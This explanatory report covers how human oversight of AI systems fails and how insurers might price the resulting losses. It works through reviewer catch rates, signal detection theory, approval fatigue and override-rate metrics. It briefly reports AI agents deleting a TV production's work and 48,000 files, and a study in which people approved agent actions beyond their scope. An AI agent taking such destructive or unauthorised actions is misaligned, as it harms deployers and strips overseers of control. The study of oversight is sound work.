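# Measuring and insuring losses from failures of human oversight of AI systems

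## Human oversight, its failures and the losses that follow

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check, correct, override or stop its outputs or actions. For example, a radiologist reads the scans that an AI tool has marked as suspicious, or a credit officer signs off on a lending tool's refusals. An engineer may read code written by an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, using other software) before the code goes live. The reviewer is the person who does the checking, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, and the provider is the organisation that built it. When a reviewer misses an error, somebody can lose money, a benefit or their health, and the deployer may have to pay. Whether an insurer can take over that cost at a sensible price depends on how well anyone can measure it.

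The purpose of oversight is to reduce harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The paper judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and insurers want to know both. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It considers oversight meaningful only if it improves decisions, so having a person present as a formality does not count.

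Deployers rely heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of these systems, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Forms of oversight

The usual forms of human oversight differ in what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If a person must approve each decision, nothing takes effect until she does. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this role a gate. If she only monitors the system and may intervene, its output takes effect unless she stops it, and they call this role a switch. An older scale of automation puts the two forms at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that moving from one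 level to the next gives the human a different kind of role.

The distinction matters for losses because it affects how people discover neglect. Neglecting a gate delays the work, and the reviewer soon hears about it, so reviewers are tempted to approve without reading. Work continues when a reviewer neglects a switch, so the first sign of trouble may be a complaint.

Other deployers let the system run and have people review samples afterwards. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and the tutors read anonymised logs of at least five conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour. Their comments led to a single update of the model, late in the course, and the tutors remained unsure whether their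 work changed anything. By then, a student given a wrong explanation in the third week would already have studied from it.

Sampling of this kind can help prevent similar errors later, but not the error under review, unless the deployer can still reverse the decision. It also usually covers few decisions. A reviewer who reads 5% of last month's decisions and spots nine in ten of the errors among them has found 4.5% of all the errors. If the deployer holds back every decision until the batch review is over, Baum and Laux class the review as real-time oversight, because a person can act before the output takes effect, however long that takes.

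People can also set limits in advance, such as a cap on the refund an AI agent may issue. Such limits mostly affect how large a loss can grow. Many deployers need several forms of oversight at once. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual reports while a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many reports.

Not everyone agrees that a gate is oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the legal sense of the term for a corrective role outside the normal chain of decision, and Faas and colleagues conclude that a gate which people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Insurers need a wider sense that includes gates, because a customer harmed by a wrongly approved decision has a loss whether or not the approval counts as oversight.

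### How oversight fails

An oversight failure is a harmful AI error that passes a human check at which a competent, properly equipped reviewer would have stopped it. A reviewer with 400 cases to clear before lunch may do nothing wrong personally, but an error she misses is still an oversight failure because the deployer set up a check that could not work. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, write of "fictional human oversight" and point to reviewers who lack time, evidence or authority. According to Gaube and colleagues, a check works only if the relevant information reaches the reviewer, she notices it and reads it correctly, she is able to act, and an effective intervention is still available. The check fails in a different way depending on which of these conditions is missing.

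Sometimes no review takes place. Tom's Hardware, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, described an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work. In software, skipped reviews can be measured. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public AI code of 224 organisations on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and counts a change as reviewed if someone other than its author formally looked at it. About 80% of changes with no trace of AI were reviewed. The rate for changes with AI traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding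 tools were in use, so part of the shortfall reflects who these contributors are, and the agents could explain only the later drop.

Review can also be nominal, with people signing off on decisions they have hardly thought about. The American news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program named PxDx let them reject a claim without opening the patient's file, and one medical director rejected roughly 60,000 in a month. Cigna disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the trade outlet Becker's, in *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, that PxDx was a simple tool to speed up payments and that the press had "grossly mischaracterized" it. PxDx may not be AI in any strong sense, and neither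 was Robodebt, the Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking those notices, but according to the EDPS, management rewarded volume and many employees processed them without checking properly. Reviewers can also approve decisions this way with any other system that presents them ready to sign.

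Frequent agreement with a system is weaker evidence of failed oversight than these cases, because people would also agree often with a system that was usually right. Police officers in Durham, England, often followed the risk scores of a tool called HART when deciding who should go to a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Confirming that requires knowing how the officers responded when the score was wrong.

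Overload is easier to document. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The volume of code changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer carried about twice the load. The company kept pace by sending part of the work through AI review and automatic approval. The number of changes that developers later reversed grew more slowly than the total number of changes. This is mildly reassuring, although developers only reverse a change once somebody has found a problem with it.

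Even with plenty of time, a reviewer may not have enough information to catch an error. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm flagged parents as possible fraudsters, and a civil servant then reviewed each case by hand. Amnesty International, in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), found that the system gave the civil servant no information about why it had produced a high risk score, so she could look for evidence of fraud in the file but could not check the reasoning behind the flag. In other cases, the evidence exists only if the reviewer produces it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that would have exposed the fault.

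Some reviewers see the error but lack the authority to act on it. In the amended complaint in *Lokken* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that the insurer UnitedHealth set targets to keep patients' stays in nursing facilities within 1% of the length its nH Predict model projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. UnitedHealth's sister company Optum rejects this. Its spokesperson told Becker's that the tool serves as a guide and plays no part in coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In Poland, public employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the formal power to change the result. The EDPS describes excessive workloads, inadequate training and unclear rules on when to override, and adds that some local managers discouraged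 or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Finally, a reviewer can act too late. A developer's agent, Claude Code, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. At about 466 files a second, a person who needed ten seconds to notice and hit stop would have lost more than 4,600 files. In March 2018, a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, whose job was to take over, had been watching a television show on her phone. They also faulted Uber, which ran the car, for a design that did too little to keep her attention on the road. That crash could equally be classed as nominal review. Real losses often combine several failures, as the Polish case does. Distinguishing the failures is useful mainly because their remedies differ, since hiring more reviewers, for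 example, does not help an adviser whose manager forbids overrides.

### The insurance terms

A company pays an insurer a premium to take on part of a possible loss. To set the premium, the insurer needs to know the frequency of claims (how many arise in a period), their severity (how much each one costs) and the exposure (the amount of insured activity that could go wrong). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) centres its pricing formula for AI agents on severity, probability and exposure. The product of the three is the expected loss, which is the average cost over many years or many similar companies. According to the paper, insurers typically use company size or revenue as a stand-in for exposure. This is a crude measure, because a firm that occasionally has AI summarise an internal document may earn as much as one that runs fleets of customer-service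 agents. A direct count of AI use would be better. The premium must exceed the expected loss because the insurer has expenses, wants a profit and may have misjudged the risk.

The deductible and the limit in the contract determine how the policyholder and the insurer split a loss. The deductible is the amount the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. With a deductible of $1,000, the insurer pays $7,000 of an $8,000 claim. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, either for one claim or for a whole year. The policyholder pays any loss above the limit.

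The wiped television season was a first-party loss, meaning damage to the policyholder's own property or business. A third-party loss is damage to somebody else for which the policyholder must pay, as when a patient sues over a wrongful refusal of care. A producer knows at once when a show has vanished, but a patient may never learn that software contributed to the refusal, or may give up after the first letter. As a result, a large share of third-party harm never becomes a claim.

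### The loss equation

For losses that pass through a human check, the probability splits into parts, one of which belongs to the reviewer:

Expected loss = decisions × AI error rate × miss rate × chance that a missed error leads to a claim × average claim

The catch rate is the share of the AI system's errors that the reviewer detects and stops, and the miss rate is one minus the catch rate. In insurance terms, the number of decisions is the exposure, the first four factors together give the frequency, and the average claim is the severity.

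In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company's AI system makes 100,000 decisions a year about customers, and a member of staff must approve each one. The system gets 1% of the decisions wrong, or 1,000 a year. Staff catch 70% of these errors and miss 300. If 5% of the missed errors lead to a claim, the company can expect 15 claims a year. At an average of $8,000 per claim, the expected annual loss is $120,000, or $1.20 per decision.

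The same sum with other catch rates shows how much depends on the reviewers:

| Catch rate | Errors missed | Claims a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 1,000 | 50 | $400,000 |
| 40% | 600 | 30 | $240,000 |
| 70% (the company's reviewers) | 300 | 15 | $120,000 |
| 90% (a competent reviewer) | 100 | 5 | $40,000 |

Each percentage point added to the reviewers' catch rate reduces the company's claims by $4,000 a year. Even its middling reviewers save it $280,000 a year in claims compared with having no reviewers.

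It would be wrong, though, to put the whole $120,000 down to bad oversight. Some errors would get past anyone. Suppose that a competent reviewer, with enough time, the right information and the authority to act, would catch 90%. The company would then still lose $40,000 a year. Only the remaining $80,000, which comes from 200 extra missed errors and 10 extra claims, is due to poor oversight. In general:

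Loss due to poor oversight = decisions × AI error rate × (competent catch rate − actual catch rate) × chance of a claim × average claim

An insurer would have to estimate this quantity to reward good review with a lower premium, and a company would want to know it before hiring more reviewers.

The equation treats a catch as all or nothing, but a person who halts an agent halfway through a deletion has missed the error and still made the claim smaller. It also omits correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn, which can cause losses too. For agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) multiplies the probability of failure and the exposure by two more factors: how much the system is allowed to change without human involvement, and how many further steps a failure passes through before someone catches it. The model is conceptual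 and has not been calibrated. In the invented company's calculation, both factors would appear as a higher average claim.

### Why the terms are hard to observe

The number of decisions is the easiest part to measure, because a company can usually count them from its logs. But when an agent takes forty steps to settle one request, the company has to choose whether to count that as one decision or forty.

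The error rate and the miss rate are much harder to estimate, because the company sees them only in combination. Its reviewers correct 700 errors a year, but nobody has a list of the 300 they miss. The same 700 corrections, 15 claims and $120,000 loss could also come from a system that made 1,750 errors, reviewers who caught only 40% of them, and a 1.4% chance that a missed error led to a claim. Yet against the 90% benchmark, poor oversight would account for $100,000 of the loss in this second case, compared with $80,000 in the first. The record of corrections is also unreliable, because it includes outputs that were right before the reviewer changed them.

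The missed errors are also unlikely to be a random sample. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that the most consequential failures tend to be plausible, close enough to ordinary work that people stop noticing them. Their paper is a perspective piece without measurements, but the point is hard to dispute for any check that relies on a person sensing that something is wrong. If plausible errors cost more or take longer to discover, an average claim based on the errors people noticed will be misleading.

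The chance of a claim depends on what injured people do, and many do nothing. Becker's summary of ProPublica's report on Cigna included the suggestion that the company may save millions of dollars a year because members do not appeal. People who do act can take years. The Cigna denials date from 2022 and the lawsuit from 2023. Courthouse News reported that a judge, in his first ruling on Cigna's motion to dismiss, threw out the claims of three plaintiffs whose requests, according to Cigna, the algorithm had never evaluated. He let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, and the ruling did not settle whether anyone was owed money. Such delays can make poor oversight look good. If only a third of the invented company's claims arrived in the year of the decision, its first-year records would show 5 claims and $40,000, the same totals it would eventually expect with a competent reviewer.

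Severity is also hard to estimate, because public databases of AI incidents rarely if ever give the exact cost in dollars, according to Trout and colleagues. Even with exact costs, an average over 15 claims would be unreliable, since one extra claim of $120,000 would double the invented company's loss for the year.

Better records alone cannot settle the 90% benchmark, because somebody has to decide who counts as competent and what counts as properly equipped. If the benchmark is 80%, the loss due to poor oversight falls from $80,000 to $40,000; if it is 95%, the loss rises to $100,000. Suppose the company's reviewers spend one minute on each decision and would need three to reach 90%. Over 100,000 decisions, the extra two minutes come to about 3,300 hours a year and would prevent $80,000 of claims. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs more than $24, the company spends more on the additional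 checking than it saves. The 90% standard could then be too strict for this company if only claims mattered, but 95% of the missed errors never lead to a claim, and some of those hurt people too. A benchmark based only on claims will therefore allow more careless review than one based on the harm.

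## How often people miss an AI system's errors

The invented company's 70% catch rate was an assumption. In several experiments where AI output or advice contained known errors, people caught fewer than half of the errors, though results varied widely between tasks. A catch rate alone is a poor measure of how well someone reviews, because a reviewer who objects to nearly everything will catch nearly every error.

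### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer may miss an error because she cannot tell it from a correct output, or she may suspect it but let it pass because she is reluctant to object. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures these causes separately as sensitivity (the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones) and response bias (the readiness to object). Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the theory as a framework for human oversight.

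Both measures need the catch rate, which the theory calls the hit rate, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer objects to. Suppose that the invented company's staff wrongly stop 2% of correct decisions. A year's 100,000 decisions then divide as follows:

| | AI decision wrong | AI decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | 700 hits | 1,980 false alarms |
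| Reviewer approves | 300 misses | 97,020 correct approvals |

These reviewers override 2.68% of decisions, and almost three quarters of those overrides are mistaken, even though the reviewers are fairly good. Staff who overrode 2,680 decisions chosen at random would have the same override rate and catch about 27 errors.

The usual formulas assume that the signs of error a reviewer sees in right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, measures response bias as the distance of her threshold for objecting from the midpoint between the curves:

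d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(98%) is about 2.05. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and a positive c means she leans towards approving. The company's staff have a d′ of 2.58 and a c of 0.76.

The catch rate can change a lot while d′ stays the same. If these reviewers became more reluctant to object and wrongly stopped only 0.5% of correct decisions, they would catch 50% of the errors, and the expected annual loss would rise from $120,000 to $200,000. If they became readier to object and caught 90% of the errors, they would also stop about 9,600 correct decisions a year, about 7,650 more than now. Catching the extra errors would save $80,000 in claims, so the change would save money overall only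 if each additional false alarm cost less than about $10.

Real reviewers can be much less sensitive. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI judge of teaching videos by planting errors among its outputs and asking experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct outputs, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those where it missed something that was. About a quarter of the ratings were of planted errors, a far higher share than reviewers would see with a good AI system.

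### Why rare errors slip through

According to figures cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), 1.47% of clinical summaries written by language models contained hallucinations (invented statements) and 3.45% left something out. A doctor checking such summaries would read about 68 for each one with a hallucination. Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are this rare, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect.

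In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In their artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of 40% or more in other experiments with untrained observers, where at most 10% of images contained a target.

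Airport Scanner, a game in which players inspect luggage, provides data on even rarer targets. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from the game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they found that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Part of this gap may come from unfamiliarity, since players had hardly seen the rarest items before.

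People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they want more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 1% to 30% of trials and one with targets in 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted strongly towards answering "nothing here" (by 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professional searchers shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. The researchers also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

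Such reluctance can be rational. A reviewer at the company who has the same d′ of 2.58 and wants to be right as often as possible should object only when a decision is more likely wrong than right. If half of all decisions were wrong, she would catch 90% of the errors. When only 1% are wrong, she needs far stronger evidence before objecting, and she would catch about 31%. If every reviewer worked this way, they would make fewer mistakes overall (about 800 a year instead of 2,280), but they would miss more of the AI system's errors (690 instead of 300), and the expected loss would rise to $276,000. A manager who scores reviewers on how often they are right therefore rewards a way of working that misses more errors.

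In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in some tasks people also get so used to giving the "nothing here" response that they give it too quickly. Pressing an "approve" button hundreds of times a day can encourage the same habit in a reviewer.

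It is uncertain how much of this carries over from pictures to loan files or computer code, partly because the effect may depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and they cite a road-hazard experiment in which the prevalence effect appeared only with such feedback. A credit officer seldom hears about the errors she approved, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on her. If the effect carries over, improvements in the AI system will reduce losses by less than the drop in its error rate suggests. If the invented company's system halved its errors to 500 a year while the catch rate fell from 70% to 50%, missed errors would fall only from 300 to 250.

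### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Most visual-search studies leave out the AI system. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in Greece that isolated the effect of believing that an AI made the error. Each of 1,339 teachers saw a piece of student work with a checklist of which answers were correct and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, as the work deserved either 8 or 2, depending on the version. Teachers were randomly told that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the outcome was its distance from the fair mark.

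When a mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average if they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI had, a difference of 14%. After adjustment for subject, county and the teachers' characteristics, the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size. Teachers ended up further from the fair mark with generous marks than with harsh ones under both labels. The distance was 1.94 points for a colleague's generous mark and 1.82 points for an AI's.

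The paper mainly reports teachers' average distance from the correct mark, not the share who corrected it, so these results do not give a catch rate. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been 3 points away. On average, teachers closed about 54% of that gap when the harsh mark came from a colleague and 47% when it came from an AI. Both figures are low for a task whose checklist made the answer nearly obvious. But nothing depended on the teachers' marks, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Reviewers might try harder if their marks affected a real student.

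The direction of an error matters to an insurer because a customer whom a lender wrongly refuses has a reason to claim, while one whom it wrongly approves usually does not. If credit officers also deferred more to an AI system's harsh decisions than to its lenient ones, they would tend to miss the errors most likely to lead to third-party claims.

Asking staff whether they trust the AI system would reveal little about this risk. The teachers generally rated the AI below a human colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness, yet they deferred more to its harsh marks. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". The label had its clearest effect among teachers who were younger, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between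 groups are uncertain.

People can also lose accuracy by second-guessing an AI system that is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 lay participants four two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question an AI model and knew that it was right most of the time. Its initial answer was correct on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants answered 55% of questions correctly before consulting the AI and 71% afterward, but would have scored 75% by always accepting its initial answer.

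Participants did little checking. The AI's initial answer was wrong on one question per participant, 192 in all, and participants got 72 of these right, a catch rate of 37.5%. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the AI itself had switched to the correct answer. Only 40 involved participants drawing out a contradiction or piecing the answer together from what they learned. Participants also ended up without the correct answer on about 100 questions that the AI had initially got right.

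People still missed errors when they had more time and money. In a follow-up study, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers read an AI model's answer to each of 48 questions and then research it online for about 20 minutes. On average, the research made the freelancers more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a second wave, in which freelancers earned $15 for each correct answer. Overall accuracy was 73% to 74%, compared with 73% for a separate group of ten people who had no AI answer. Both studies used models from 2023 and questions far outside most participants' knowledge, so they are most relevant to companies whose reviewers could not do the AI system's task themselves.

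Wrong advice misleads professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

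Some of these readers would presumably have rated the same images correctly without help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnostic accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. A company therefore cannot use its staff's unaided accuracy to estimate how many AI errors they will catch, because staff who see the AI system's answer first are no longer judging independently.

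Some errors are harder to catch than others. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used an AI assistant to pick the legal provision that a piece of online content broke. When the AI was wrong, their odds of choosing correctly were about ten times as high if its suggestion was entirely out of scope as if it was a near miss. For example, if people chose correctly in 30% of near misses, odds ten times as high would mean choosing correctly in about 81% of out-of-scope cases. People given "evaluative AI", which is designed to help them weigh the options themselves, chose correctly 28 percentage points more often when the AI was wrong than people given a conventional explanation.

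For the invented company, suppose that half of the 1,000 errors are obvious and half are near misses, and that staff catch 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the near misses. This gives the same 70% catch rate as before. If an update to the AI system then removes 400 of the obvious errors, the catch rate drops to 53%, even though staff are as good at catching each kind of error as they were. The number of missed errors falls only slightly, from 300 to 280. An insurer that saw only the lower catch rate might wrongly conclude that staff had become careless.

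Near misses also weaken the case for a second reviewer. If two reviewers each caught 70% of all errors independently, 90 of 1,000 errors would get past both. With the mix of errors above, about 150 would, because both reviewers tend to overlook the same near misses. *Flow-by-Flow* describes an American case in which neither the lawyer who filed invented legal precedents nor the trial court caught them. The trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later threw out.

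### Workload and approval fatigue

AI agents ask for permission often, and people who answer the same kind of request all day may stop reading the requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They also argue that long use of AI systems erodes the skills a reviewer needs, so her sensitivity could decline over the years. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and much of the direct evidence on agents comes from developers' reports of their own habits.

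In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Such actions include running commands and reading files, which can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions this way, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests.

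Self-reports of this kind do not measure the miss rate, because most of the unread requests were probably harmless. Some developers may also be checking in a different way. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users had replaced approving each action in advance, which Baum and Laux call a gate, with interrupting the agent when needed, which they call a switch.

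In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and the time they had. The paper also cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

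If each review uses up some of a person's attention, sending them every action may be less safe than sending only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation based on 125 actions that a coding agent might take. A filter gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity. After that, her chance of stopping a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, she reaches the floor at her 65th.

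| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through at 100% escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, the least danger gets through when the filter escalates 64% to 72% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, and he acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a real one can take a break. The percentages are a poor guide to policy because Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. At the invented company, only 1% of decisions are wrong, so a filter that escalated 64% of them would send reviewers mostly correct ones.

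The trade-off still exists, and the company can calculate it with its own figures. Suppose reviewers who check every decision catch 70% of 1,000 errors. If a filter then lets 40% of decisions take effect without review, and these contain 100 of the errors, the reviewers would see the other 900. They would have to catch 700 of those, or 78%, for the company to do no worse than before. That improvement seems plausible for an overloaded team that now has 40% fewer decisions to review, but less so for a team that already had plenty of time.

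### Evidence of better checking

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people working with AI systems. Some of the studies reported automation bias, while others found little or none. Results differed even among studies in which domain experts had the same kind of task, accepting or rejecting a single recommendation.

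Experience with familiar tasks seems to help people catch an AI system's errors. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the least experienced, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often than their colleagues do. But a professional title does not guarantee better detection. Digital Health Insights reported on experiments in which doctors appeared no better than lay people at noticing an AI system's classification errors.

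Some experts rely on AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Such reviewers would let fewer AI errors through than deferential ones, but they would also overrule the system when it was right.

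Medical practice also offers some reassurance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received material from a chatbot before they saw a patient. If these doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, their clinical notes should have looked different from those of doctors without it. A classification test could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in a real clinic. It does not show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught, because the analysis compared notes and did not examine responses to known errors.

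AI can also help reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant does not respond. An AI assistant that pointed them to the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and made them 24% to 34% faster. The errors were in the case files, not in an AI system's decisions, but a company could give its reviewers similar help.

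The most encouraging evidence on workload comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, in which He and colleagues studied the company that had ordered a doubling of output. The company's 802 developers doubled their code changes per person, and the share of changes they later reversed did not rise. If fatigue had impaired these reviewers as much as it impaired Turan's simulated reviewer, more faulty changes should have passed review, and some should have been discovered later. However, people no longer did all of the checking, and reviewers could have caught a smaller share of errors without raising the reversal rate if the changes contained fewer errors.

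### What an insurer can use

Insurers price many ordinary risks from a rate table, which lists a rate for each class of policyholder. The published catch rates are not enough to build such a table for human oversight. For example, two of them, neither from work resembling the invented company's, give very different expected annual losses for that company. The loss would be $320,000 if its staff caught 20% of errors, roughly the share of cases that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly after wrong advice. It would be $32,000 if they caught 92%, the rate for the more common items in Airport Scanner.

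Averaging the studies would not help either, because their designs bias the results in different directions. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the main set of mammograms, and the AI was wrong on 25% of Recchia and colleagues' questions. The invented company's system is wrong only 1% of the time, and its reviewers might well catch a smaller share of such rare errors. But they might catch a larger share because they know their own products and customers, while most of Recchia and colleagues' participants did not know contract law or Lojban.

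An insurer can still use the research to decide what to ask applicants. Miss rates depend on the task, the type of error and the reviewer's workload, so an application form could ask whether reviewers can do the AI system's task themselves, how many cases they review per hour and whether they form a view before seeing the system's answer. The answers would help an underwriter rank companies, but not estimate any one company's miss rate. That requires results from the company's own reviewers, for example from seeded tests, in which known errors are hidden among real cases. These tests should use the kinds of error the system makes and take place under a normal workload, because a rested reviewer looking for obvious mistakes will catch far more than she would in her normal work.

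## Measuring how well a company's reviewers work

A company that has people review an AI system's decisions can usually look up how often the reviewers override the system, but the override rate does not measure how many errors they missed. To estimate the catch rate, which is the share of errors that reviewers catch, the company also needs evidence about the missed errors. It can plant known errors, have a second person review the same cases, or wait until later events show which decisions were wrong.

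### Override rate, agreement and review time

The override rate mixes justified objections with mistaken ones:

Override rate = AI error rate × catch rate + (1 − AI error rate) × false-alarm rate

As a result, very different teams can have the same override rate. All three teams below override 1% of 100,000 decisions. Each missed error costs $400 on average (a 5% chance of an $8,000 claim), as at the invented company.

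| AI error rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Errors missed | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 0 | $0 |
| 1% | 1% (objecting at random) | 1% | 990 | $396,000 |
| 5% | 20% | 0% | 4,000 | $1,600,000 |

ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, treats an override rate consistently below 5% as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but adds that the AI may just be accurate. At the invented company, flawless reviewers would override only 1% of decisions, so they would look suspicious by this standard. ThinkTech suggests comparing the rate with a baseline from the first weeks of use, when reviewers were more vigilant. This comparison works only if the AI's error rate has stayed the same since then.

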